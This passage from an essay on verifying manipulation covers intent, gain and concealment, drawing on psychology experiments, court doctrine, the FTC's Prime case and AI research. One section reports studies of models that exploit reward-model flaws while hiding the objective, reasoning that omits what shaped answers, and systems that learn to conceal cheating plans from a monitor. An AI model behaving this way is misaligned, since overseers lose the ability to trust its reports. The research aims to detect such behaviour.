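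More recent work suggests that people know themselves better than earlier studies implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked participants to make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine attributes, and then to report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlations between these reports and the weights that best explained the actual choices were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

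Other people saw the same choices and were paid to work out how the chooser had made them. Their answers were less accurate than the choosers' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which suggests that the choosers knew something that observers could not infer from the choices. The choosers were much less reliable about their overall method, with only between a third and a half correctly reporting which mental shortcuts they had used.

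If managers are like these participants, it is worth asking them how much they cared about revenue and how much about clarity, and their answers may reveal more than their designs do. But the participants answered immediately, knew to pay attention to how they were choosing, and had nothing to lose by telling the truth. A manager answering a regulator's lawyer three years later is in a very different position. These experiments measure how well people know their reasons, and a manipulator who knows them can still lie about them.

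### When nobody in the firm had the aim

Suppose three managers at the news site vote unanimously to keep the six screens. The first thinks the screens prevent accidental cancellations, the second does not want to pay for a redesign, and only the third hopes that readers will get tired and give up. It would be odd to say that the firm aimed to wear readers down, because the other two votes would have kept the screens anyway. If the other two had instead deferred to the third manager, saying he understood subscriptions, his aim would be a much better candidate for the firm's aim.

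So an investigator has to find out what each person in a firm thought and how they combined their views. American law partly addresses this problem for knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Courts have been more reluctant to assemble an intent to deceive this way, and for good reason. One employee may know that readers miss the link while another wants to keep readers subscribed, without either wanting to make readers miss the link in order to keep them.

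Automated testing of designs can remove even the third manager, because the software picks the winning page and nobody needs to know why it won. But someone still decided that the software should minimise cancellations, and whether it should also count complaints or refund requests from people who thought they had already cancelled. Those decisions are usually in writing, since an engineer had to enter them.

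An investigator may be able to establish intent in the weak sense that people wanted readers to stay. To show recklessness, the investigator would also need evidence that those people knew, or had been warned, that such software tends to find confusing pages. An intention to confuse is even harder to establish, and there may have been none if nobody looked at the winning page.

### How observers judge intent

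An investigator who has gathered all this evidence still has to judge it, and people's judgements of intent depend on more than the influencer's state of mind. Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits. Some participants read that it would also harm the environment, and the others that it would help. In both versions, the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits, and the programme has the predicted effect. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said he caused it intentionally, but only 23% of the others said he helped the environment intentionally.

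Other researchers have repeated the result many times, including in *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large replication project, but they disagree about what it means. When Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle (2010) let participants choose among several descriptions of what the chairman had done, most said he had harmed the environment "knowingly", and very few chose "intentionally". Participants who had to answer yes or no may have said yes because "no" seemed to excuse him.

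The chairman closely resembles a publisher who is told that a new cancellation page will raise revenue and confuse readers, and who replies that she doesn't care about the confusion. By analogy, many people would say that she confused her readers intentionally. She did not aim to confuse them, but she was reckless in Baron's sense and indifferent in Klenk's. Knobe did not ask about manipulation, but his studies suggest that when witnesses or jurors call an influence intentional, some may mean only that someone foresaw the harm and did not mind.

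This is a problem when calibrating external signs against verdicts from judges who know each flow's full story. If the judges find intent more readily where customers lost money, harm and intent will appear to go together even if they are unrelated. An agency that then used harm as a sign of intent would be overconfident. One remedy is to give the judges the memos without telling them what happened to the customers.

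In *When Attention-Getting Advertising Tactics Elicit Consumer Inferences of Manipulative Intent*, Margaret Campbell (1995) studied how consumers infer manipulative intent from tactics such as delaying the brand name in a television advertisement. She proposed that viewers compare what they get out of an advertisement with what they put into it, and suspect manipulation when the exchange seems unfair. A viewer who waits half a minute to learn the brand of a battery may feel used, but might not mind the same delay if the advertisement is amusing. In her experiments, viewers who inferred manipulative intent thought less of the advertisement and the brand.

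Whether people draw this inference also depends on how much attention they have to spare. Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000) used scenes in which a salesperson flatters a shopper. Some participants took the shopper's role and were busy with the shopping, while others just watched. Both groups noticed the ulterior motive when it was obvious, but when it was less obvious, the shoppers found the salesperson more sincere than the observers did.

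Both studies show what makes people suspicious, but neither tested whether their inferences were correct, because the researchers had no independent measure of what a real advertiser or salesperson wanted. An honest but tedious advertisement may seem manipulative, while a flattering salesperson may not, especially to a customer busy trying on a jacket. Thinking about tactics does not always make people suspicious. Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson (2017) found that it can make them trust a seller more if they consider the tactic credible. Customer complaints are therefore an uncertain guide to a firm's aims, and a lack of complaints is even less reliable.

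### How courts infer intent

Courts cannot observe intent, but they routinely establish it from several kinds of evidence that the experiments left out.

People judging someone's intent begin with that person's conduct. Someone who locks a door when a guest tries to leave probably wants the guest to stay. This reasoning has limits, at least in criminal trials. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people to intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. Jurors may draw that conclusion from the evidence, but they must be free not to.

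Repetition makes an innocent explanation less likely. In 1915 an English court tried George Joseph Smith for murdering his wife, who had drowned in the bath. The judge let the jury hear that two other women had drowned in their baths after marrying him. A publisher with four news sites might claim that each site's six-screen cancellation route was an accident. If each site has a one in ten chance of acquiring such a route by accident, and the accidents are independent, the chance of all four doing so is one in ten thousand. But if the sites share billing software, a single accident could explain all four, so an investigator should check for this before multiplying the chances.

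Rejected alternatives are especially useful because they test the firm's explanation. If the designers say that the six screens prevent accidental cancellations, one confirmation screen would probably do that just as well. If the firm tried one screen, found that it prevented accidents, and went back to six, its explanation does not account for the other five. The firm may have had another innocent reason for using six, but it would have to give that reason.

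Documents can provide more direct evidence of intent, since people wrote many of them before they had any reason to prepare a defence. But firms learn from one another's lawsuits, and a company whose lawyers have trained staff to avoid certain words will leave a less incriminating record than a careless competitor with better intentions.

These methods also require less certainty than philosophers sometimes assume. A civil court usually needs to find only that a claim is more likely true than not. For most purposes short of punishment, an investigator does not have to rule out every innocent explanation.

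### Amazon Prime

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon shows how much of this evidence an agency can collect, and how much time and litigation that can take. The FTC began investigating Prime enrolment and cancellation in March 2021. It used civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, and Amazon objected that they asked for too much. The FTC sued in June 2023 and obtained more files and testimony through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. In July 2025 the judge, John Chun, criticised Amazon for withholding documents by wrongly claiming that they were confidential communications with lawyers.

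The FTC also quoted an internal description of unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". It alleged that Amazon had named its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. *Business Insider* had reported in 2022, from leaked documents, that cancellations fell by 14% at one point after Amazon introduced the process, and that the company had tried clearer sign-up pages but dropped them when fewer people joined.

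These items support different conclusions. The name suggests that somebody knew the process was long, but employees give projects silly names for many reasons. The "cancer" remark is good evidence that somebody knew people were joining without meaning to. The abandoned pages, if the report is accurate, are better evidence of a choice, because managers had a clearer version and dropped it for a reason connected with sign-ups. Together with the rejection of a simpler cancellation process, this fits Baron's notion of recklessness well. It doesn't meet Noggle's requirement, since a manager could have believed that the people who joined through the less clear page were happy to have done so.

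The law did not require the FTC to settle that. Its main claim rested on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which applies when a company treats a customer's silence as agreement to go on paying. The company must:

- disclose the important terms clearly before it takes the customer's billing information;
- get the customer's express informed consent before charging; and
- provide a simple way to stop the charges.

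A company can break any of these rules without intending to trick anyone. On 17 September 2025, shortly before the trial, Judge Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the first rule by taking billing information before disclosing the terms. He could determine this from the order of events on the page.

State of mind still affected which remedies the FTC could obtain. To win a civil penalty, the FTC had to show that the company actually knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances fairly implied such knowledge. The FTC had also sued individual executives, and to make them pay it would generally have to show that they knew about the misconduct, were recklessly indifferent to it or deliberately avoided finding out. The internal messages were relevant to both issues, but the FTC did not have to prove on either that anyone wanted customers to be confused.

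Amazon settled on 25 September, a few days into the trial, so the jury never decided what the executives knew, and no court found that Amazon had set out to manipulate its customers. Without admitting wrongdoing, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling easy. After four and a half years and many documents, the public has strong evidence about what some employees knew and a reasonable basis for arguing about what their superiors wanted.

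### Defining intent for AI systems

An AI system has no memos that investigators could seize as evidence of intent, and many people doubt that it has intentions at all. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, treats intention as one component of manipulation but notes that proving an AI system's criminal intent may be hard or impossible. One response is to define intent by how a system's choices depend on their expected results, which doesn't require deciding whether the system is conscious.

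Carroll and colleagues summarise two definitions of intent. The first, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, starts with intended actions. A system intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected the action to have at least as much value as any alternative. An action's expected value is the value to the system of each possible result, weighted by how likely the system thinks that result is.

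This shows only that the system meant to do what it did. To decide which *results* it intended, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask, roughly, whether the system would have liked some other action at least as much if the result were going to happen anyway. If so, the result was part of the reason for the action.

Suppose the news site's chat assistant receives 10 points when a reader stays and loses 1 point for sending a long message. It can send a short message that confirms the cancellation, after which the reader leaves, or a long one that makes her ashamed of leaving, after which she stays. The short message is worth 0 points and the long one 9, so the assistant sends the long one. Holding the shame fixed and comparing the messages again would show whether the assistant intended to shame her.

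| What keeps the reader | Long message, with shame held fixed | Short message, with shame held fixed | Did the assistant intend the shame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shame | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| A half-price offer in the long message | 9 | 0 | No |

In the first row, the assistant would have saved a point if the reader had already been ashamed, so the long message was meant to shame her. In the second row, her shame doesn't help the assistant, which would need the long message anyway because of the offer. She reads the same words and feels the same shame in both cases.

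The second definition, by Hal Ashton, draws on criminal law. According to Carroll and colleagues, his most basic version says that a system intends a result through an action if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that the action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. Applying this version to the first row could give a different result. If the assistant can observe whether readers stay but not how they feel, it intends to keep them but not to shame them. On Noggle's account, that difference could decide whether the assistant acted manipulatively.

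Both definitions require knowing what the system is trying to achieve and what it expects its actions to cause. The example stipulated both. An observer would need the points to tell which message the assistant preferred, and its model of the reader to tell whether it expected the shame or the offer to keep her. Her actual reasons are not enough, because the assistant could be wrong about them, just as a person can intend to flatter someone but only annoy them.

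The training objective is only a rough guide to what a system is trying to achieve, because the system may have learned to pursue something slightly different. Its model of the world is harder to find. Carroll and colleagues note that language models, and many systems that learn by trial and error, have no separate component that stores their expectations. A system might have learned that certain sentences are followed by fewer cancellations without representing the reader's feelings at all. Shame would then be the real reason the reader stayed, but it would not appear anywhere in the system's calculation.

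### Measuring intent in language models

A tester can get round this by changing the situation and watching what the system does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea and shows how to apply it to the behaviour of language models and other learning systems. A tester could tell the chat assistant that a reader's subscription will continue whatever she says. If the assistant then stops trying to shame readers, it was probably doing so to keep them subscribed. If it carries on, it may just be imitating the sales talk in its training data. The test works only if the assistant believes what it is told, and a system that recognised the test might behave differently.

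Related work measures how hard a model tries. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) estimated how well models could do a task from their performance on its parts, then compared this estimate with their performance on the whole task. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. This comparison helps distinguish purposeful from incidental behaviour, but the researchers gave the models the goal, whereas someone investigating manipulation has to discover it.

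Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to keep quiet about doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and the researchers had planted the objective, so a naturally learned one might be less clearly defined. Still, the result resembles the difference between a court that can read a company's files and a customer who can see only its cancellation page.

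Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator could search it for evidence of intent, but it can leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models questions with a hint about the answer, such as a note that an expert favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Like the students who named Tide, the models usually gave some other reason. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may well differ for later ones.

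A system's reasoning can still be evidence of intent. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found that a second model could often catch a system cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning, where the system sometimes stated its plan outright. But when they penalised the system for such thoughts during training, it learned to cheat without mentioning the plan. A written plan to make a reader ashamed is therefore fairly good evidence of intent, particularly if the behaviour changes when the plan would no longer serve its purpose. Reasoning that mentions only the reader's interests is much weaker evidence of innocence, and weaker still if developers have trained the system to produce reasoning that looks acceptable.

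## Whether gains can be traced, and what they show

Investigators who cannot find out what someone wanted may still find out who profited. The news site's accounts record every payment. But the accounts are useful only if gain is related to manipulation, and some manipulators seem to gain nothing.

### Manipulation for the target's own good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He might, for example, exaggerate how harshly her other friends will judge her if she returns. He makes no money from this, and he may lose her friendship if she finds out. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* calls such behaviour "paternalistic manipulation", because the manipulator is neither working against the target's interests nor seeking a benefit.

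It is hard to deny that Irving manipulates Tonya, though someone who thinks manipulation requires a gain could do so. Even people who think he did the right thing may feel that it would have been better to keep her from going back without manipulating her. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, similarly denies that all manipulation involves exploitation.

Irving is also a difficult case for Renzo, who thinks manipulation is wrong because it uses the target's ability to act on reasons to serve the manipulator's ends. But Irving seems to be serving Tonya's ends. Renzo answers, as he would about the publisher who wears a reader down for her own good, that Irving is still imposing an end of his own. Irving has made Tonya's happiness his end, and does not treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

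If we use this reply to defend the gain condition, and say that Irving gains because he achieves his end, then every deliberate influence that works produces a gain. A friend who accurately reminds Tonya why she decided to leave has the same end as Irving, and would also gain by achieving it. A passer-by who gives a tourist directions to the station, wanting her to find it, would gain when she does. An investigator who knew what the influencer wanted, and that it happened, would have nothing further to verify. Renzo does not use the reply this way. He objects to how Irving treats Tonya, and the friend who reasons with her does not treat her that way.

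Counting Irving's relief as a gain doesn't help either, since the friend would be just as relieved. The term "gain" is useful only if it means a benefit, such as money, votes or company, beyond the satisfaction of achieving one's aim. Manipulation does not require a gain in that narrower sense. Such a gain could still be evidence, because it gives the influencer a motive that Irving lacks.

### Gains that leave no record

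Money is the easiest gain to trace, but it may not go to the manipulator. When a fundraiser flatters a donor into giving, the charity gets the money, and the fundraiser may gain only a better chance of keeping his job.

Other gains are harder to find. A man who makes his sister feel guilty for moving abroad may get longer phone calls, but no observer could say how many she would have made out of affection. Someone who belittles a colleague in meetings may gain status only if others start deferring to him, which could take months and have several causes. The news site gets data from the form on the fourth cancellation screen, where readers give their reasons for leaving. It might use the answers to keep other readers or never look at them, and its accounts would probably look the same either way.

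Loyalty is especially easy to misjudge because a design can increase revenue this month but reduce it next year. Readers who struggled to cancel may never subscribe again, and a firm that only counts cancellations will not notice.

### What the six screens earn

To calculate a gain, an investigator has to compare what the influencer received with what they would have received otherwise. In an invented example, the news site charges $10 a month, and 2,000 readers start to cancel. The site randomly assigns each of them to either the six-screen route or a two-screen one, and nobody accepts the half-price offer. Readers who stay pay for four more months on average. Some of those who leave rejoin later and pay an average of $60 each by the end of the year.

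| | Six screens | Two screens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who start to cancel | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Readers who stay | 400 | 150 | +250 |
| Payments from those who stay | $16,000 | $6,000 | +$10,000 |
| Readers who leave and later rejoin | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| Payments from those who rejoin | $2,400 | $6,000 | −$3,600 |
| Total payments | $18,400 | $12,000 | +$6,400 |

The site gained $6,400, which it could calculate only because it had tried both routes. An outsider who knew only that 400 readers had stayed might estimate $16,000. That estimate is too high because 150 of them would have stayed anyway, perhaps after changing their minds, and the longer route discouraged some readers from coming back.

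The answer also depends on which alternative the six screens are compared with. If the site would otherwise have made readers telephone an office that opened three mornings a week, the screens may have cost it money. Comparing each reader's payments before and after she saw the screens would not remove the need to choose an alternative. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change without being manipulated, so their earlier state is a poor guide to what would have happened without the influence.

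Ienca's "asymmetry of outcome" also requires comparing the manipulator's gain with what the target gained or lost. Suppose 200 of the 250 extra readers hardly open the site and think a month's access is worth $1. Each loses $9 a month for four months, so together they lose $7,200. The other 50 read the site every day, think it is worth $12 a month, and together gain $400 over the four months. As a group, the 250 readers are $6,800 worse off than if they had left, not counting the time they spent on the screens.

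Login records might show which readers used the site, but not what it was worth to them. Whether the 50 satisfied readers benefited also depends on what makes something good for a person. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* defends the view that something like pleasure or knowledge is good for a person only if she is willing to have it, and she may be unwilling to have it in a particular way. On this view, a reader who wanted to leave, gave up, and later enjoyed the paper did not necessarily benefit from being kept on the site, but she did benefit if enjoyment is good for her whether or not she wanted it. Two auditors could therefore agree on every payment and still disagree about whether the outcome favoured the site over that reader.

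Even an undisputed gain wouldn't show how the site had obtained it. A short cancellation page with a truthful note about a crossword archive might also retain 250 extra readers and earn $6,400. Most of those readers might never open the archive and so lose money too, even though the site had only told them something true and relevant. The site would also earn the same amount from its six screens whether they came from merged billing systems or were designed to wear readers down.

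### Looking for an incentive instead

An investigator who cannot measure a gain may be able to show that the influencer stood to make one. For example, a retention manager's contract might promise her a bonus if fewer than half of the readers who start to cancel go through with it. This incentive exists whether or not she earns the bonus, so an investigator can identify it even when the attempt fails and produces no gain.

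For AI systems, researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, which shows what a system decides, what its decisions affect, and what its designers trained it to maximise. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts, adapted from work by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. If the news site used such a system to choose articles, a diagram covering two days would have six nodes:

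- *s*₁ is the reader's state on the first day, including her mood and interests.
- *a*₁ is the system's first decision, which article to show her. An arrow runs from *s*₁ to *a*₁ because the system takes her state into account.
- *r*₁ is the first reward, for example the minutes she spends reading. It depends on her state and on the article, so arrows run to it from *s*₁ and *a*₁.
- *s*₂ is her state on the second day. Arrows run to it from *s*₁, because people stay much the same overnight, and from *a*₁, because the article may have changed her.
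- *a*₂ is the second decision, which depends on *s*₂.
- *r*₂ is the second reward, which depends on *s*₂ and *a*₂.

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if it can affect its own reward by affecting that thing. In the diagram, this means that a path of arrows leads from one of the system's decisions through that thing to a reward, as the path from *a*₁ to *s*₂ to *r*₂ does. A system that maximises the total reward over both days therefore has an incentive to influence *s*₂, the reader's state on the second day. It has no such incentive over *s*₁, because no arrow leads there from any of its decisions.

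Suppose a calm article would hold a reader's attention for five minutes today and leave her unchanged, so she reads for five minutes again tomorrow. An alarming one would hold it for only four minutes today but make her anxious, and tomorrow she would read for nine. A system that maximises reading time over both days would choose the alarming article, which gets 13 minutes instead of 10, but one that maximises only today's would choose the calm one. For the same reason, Carroll and colleagues warn that systems which optimise over longer periods have more opportunities to manipulate.

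The diagram shows that the system has an incentive to change the reader's state in ways that increase how much she reads, but not that it manipulates anyone. Training may have given the system too little data to learn that anxious readers come back, or the system may have settled on a strategy that works fairly well without ever trying alarming articles. Even if it does act on the incentive, it may not manipulate her, because many changes that increase reading are harmless or good for her. For example, an article that clearly explains how an election works might also lead to more reading tomorrow, through the same path in the diagram.

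A system can also behave manipulatively without an incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues mention that a system with random initial settings could, with very low probability, do something highly manipulative before it had learned anything. Imitation is a more realistic example. A language model trained to predict text from the internet may reproduce a guilt trip because people write them. Its reward during training depended only on matching the text, not on how a reader would later respond to the guilt trip. An investigator who examined only the reward would miss this behavior, which is why Carroll and colleagues say that the whole training set-up matters, including the data.

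Incentives are still worth investigating, partly because designers can change them. Designers could reward the news site's system only for the current day's reading, or penalise it for altering readers' moods. Carroll and colleagues expect a significant share of the manipulative behaviour AI systems learn in practice to come from training incentives. But drawing the diagram involves judgement, such as whether to treat a reader's beliefs and preferences as separate nodes. A diagram that leaves out her mood cannot show an incentive to change it.

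*Strengthening the EU AI Act* suggests combining incentive with other signs. It would count a technique as purposefully manipulative when an AI system receives a reward, aims at an outcome through a specific action, and acts in a way people are largely unaware of. This combination avoids treating every system that profits from changing what people do as manipulative, but it brings back the problem of establishing what the system aims at.

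### Gains that call for an explanation

Courts have an older way of combining gain with other evidence. Under the English doctrine of undue influence, a court can set aside a gift or contract that one person obtained by abusing their influence over another. The person who made the gift can try to prove the abuse directly, or she can show that she placed trust and confidence in the recipient and that the transaction calls for an explanation because ordinary motives such as friendship or charity don't readily account for it. If she shows both, the court will infer undue influence unless the recipient produces evidence against it. In some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, she doesn't have to prove that she trusted the recipient.

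The leading case on gifts is *Allcard v Skinner*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1887. Mary Allcard had joined a Protestant sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given almost all her property to its head, Miss Skinner. The sisterhood's rules forbade sisters to seek advice from outsiders without permission. After leaving, Allcard waited about six years before suing to recover what remained of the property. The court held that she could have challenged the gifts, because she had made them under the influence of her vows and without independent advice, but the majority decided that she had waited too long.

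Nobody showed that Miss Skinner schemed to get the money. She had used it for the sisterhood's charitable work, and Lord Justice Lindley found no improper pressure beyond what inevitably came from Allcard's training, her vows and the sisterhood's rules. The legal test concerned the transfer and the relationship, and did not require a selfish motive or personal profit.

To rebut the inference, the recipient has to show that the giver acted freely. The usual evidence is that she took advice from an independent, competent adviser who knew the relevant facts. This may not be enough, since a person can fully understand that she is giving away her house and still do it because somebody else dominates her. A court therefore considers what the advice was and whether it freed her to decide for herself.

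The inference depends on trust as well as gain. Every shop gains from its sales, so a rule that presumed influence from gain alone would make every sale suspect. The news site's readers do not entrust their affairs to the publisher, and $10 a month needs no special explanation. But if an elderly reader gave $50,000 to the site's financial columnist after he had privately advised her about her savings for a year, a court could reasonably ask him to explain the gift, even without further evidence such as a suspicious letter.

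Even if he failed to explain it, the court would not necessarily have found manipulation. Undue influence also includes threats and domination, and the presumption exists to protect people in vulnerable relationships as well as to discover what happened. But the presumption shows how gain can be useful to someone who cannot prove intent. The recipient can be asked to explain the gain, and is often the person best placed to do so.

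### Telling the target who profits

A presumption helps the target after the transaction, but regulators often try to help beforehand by making advisers disclose what they stand to gain. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether this works. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in several jars after seeing each jar briefly from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars more closely, suggested a value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, and others when their estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses learned of that incentive.

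Advisers who benefited from accuracy suggested an average of about $16.50 a jar. Those who benefited from high guesses suggested about $20 if their interest was secret and about $24 if it was disclosed. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough, and their guesses averaged about $18, compared with about $17 among estimators who didn't know. They also earned less than those estimators, while their advisers earned more.

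Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the other person to discount the advice has a strategic reason to exaggerate further. Disclosure may also make advisers feel morally licensed to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found evidence for both mechanisms and showed that disclosure backfires when recipients do not discount the advice enough. One remedy was to let recipients see biased and unbiased advice side by side.

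Later experiments have given mixed results on how general the effect is. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure could reduce bias when people could pay to punish an adviser. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) summarised their result in the title *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins, but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

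Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the more encouraging experiments apply to medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in the laboratory when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. But a surgeon who earns more by operating may sincerely believe in the operation, so a patient who learns of the gain still doesn't know whether it has affected the advice, or how much to discount it.

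Disclosure can also put pressure on the person it is meant to protect. Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain (2013) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation of bias. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private or change their minds later. The patient might therefore be better off hearing about the fee from somebody else and going home before deciding.

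These experiments are about disclosing what the influencer gains, not how the influence works. Disclosing the publisher's gain would add almost nothing at the news site, because readers already know that the publisher earns $10 for each month they stay, and knowing this does not make the grey link easier to find.

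## Whether non-transparency can be observed, and what it shows

Non-transparency concerns what readers know and could easily learn, which a photograph of the grey link on the fifth screen does not show. It may still look like the easiest of the four conditions to verify, because anyone can take that photograph and measure how pale the link is. Even if non-transparency were verified, it is unclear how much it would prove, since some manipulators work in the open and many innocent influences go unnoticed.

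### Manipulation as hidden influence

Some writers think an influence is manipulative because it is hidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Alan Ware suggested an early version of this view in 1981, in which the target does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They call an influence covert if the target is not conscious of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. A reader who hasn't noticed that the news site lists its most expensive plan first, but would see why if she thought about it for a moment, is not under a hidden influence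 in this sense.

Klenk rejects the definition but explains its appeal with what he calls the demarcation dilemma. Suppose someone influences you openly. If you go along willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with the influence, and if you go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Something else seems to be needed to make manipulation a separate category, and hiddenness is an obvious candidate.

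The definition may not be entirely external, though it looks that way. Carroll and colleagues quote Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum as saying that manipulators influence people "intentionally and covertly". Klenk thinks the most plausible version requires the influencer to hide the influence on purpose, and to succeed. These requirements give different results for a designer who wants to keep subscribers but made the link grey only because grey is the newspaper's house colour. She intends to influence readers but not to hide anything from them. Under either requirement, an observer who has shown that readers missed the link still has to ask what somebody intended.

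### What the target may not know

People can be ignorant of an influence in different ways. A reader may not know that it exists, for example if the site offers her a smaller discount than her neighbour. She may see it without knowing how it works. Every reader sees the list of losses, but not everyone knows that people tend to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Or she may be wrong about the influence's purpose. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, drawing on earlier work about subliminal techniques, also includes ignorance of effects. Someone can know that an advertisement is trying to persuade her, and how, without noticing that it has changed her mind.

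Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to which kind of ignorance matters. Users of an AI system may not know how it makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating. If ignorance of the mechanism is enough, almost every recommendation system is non-transparent, because few users could explain how one works. If the target must not know that the influence exists, most of what happens on the six screens is transparent, and only the grey link is in doubt.

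Hidden purpose raises a particular problem because whether a purpose is hidden depends on the manipulator's intent, which is an internal condition. Suppose a reader believes that the form asking why she is leaving exists to improve the newspaper. Its purpose is open if the managers added it for that reason, but hidden if they added it to tire her out. The form and her belief about it are the same in both cases. Anyone who wanted to use hidden purpose as a proxy for intent would therefore have to discover the intent first, which would make the proxy unnecessary.

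An investigator can sometimes show that a stated purpose is false without knowing the real one. If nobody at the site has ever opened the answers to the form, the managers are not keeping the form to read them. But that evidence comes from the firm's records. An outsider can usually see only that a site gives no reason for a design, which is as normal as a supermarket not explaining why the milk is at the back.

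### Guilt trips, peer pressure and other open influences

Klenk collects cases that suggest manipulation need not be hidden, because a person can see what is going on and still be manipulated. In one, from Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is too dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk adds that she may know exactly why he is saying this and still give in. In another case, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, an employee is competing for a promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, all without hiding his aim. She relapses, and he gets the job. Peer pressure can be just as open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of adolescents who press a friend to smoke and make it obvious what they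 want.

Defenders of the definition can reclassify these cases. They may call the influence coercion if the target knows about it and cannot resist it. If she could resist but doesn't, they may say that she acted on bad reasons and that the decision is still her own. Carroll and colleagues similarly classify influence that the target knows about as persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't.

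The daughter is a difficult case for this reply. Her father doesn't coerce her, just as Cohen's sales representatives don't coerce the doctors they visit. More plausibly, bad reasons moved her, but bad reasons also move someone who is persuaded by an honest but poor argument. That description leaves out what people dislike about guilt trips, which is that the father works on her feelings about her parents because he could not change her mind about New York.

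Another reply is that the target has missed something after all. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt that she should stay childless. A defender could say that she understands the campaign and its methods but cannot detect its effect on her feelings. This saves the definition only by treating ignorance of an influence's effects as enough to make it non-transparent, and people are seldom fully aware of what has affected their feelings.

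That reply is less convincing for a wartime case that Klenk takes from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville. Japanese propagandists promise good treatment to African American soldiers who defect. The African American soldiers know that the promise is a trick, but the white soldiers do not know that they know. Trust breaks down, and the army withdraws the African American units. Klenk argues that the Americans are manipulated even though they are aware of the scheme. The white soldiers know what the propagandists are doing but not what their comrades believe.

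Klenk also objects that, on this definition, manipulation stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. Suppose a car salesman asks a customer to imagine what the customer's colleagues would think if they saw him in the more expensive model. If the customer realises that the salesman is playing on his pride, the definition implies that he was not manipulated, even though the salesman did what he would have done to a less alert customer. Klenk thinks this wrongly makes manipulation depend on how the target reacts, and sometimes on luck. He worries that the definition would encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. He also suggests that it would oblige targets to see through manipulation and make them partly at fault if they failed. This last argument is weak, because a burglar is no less guilty if the householder could have locked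 the door.

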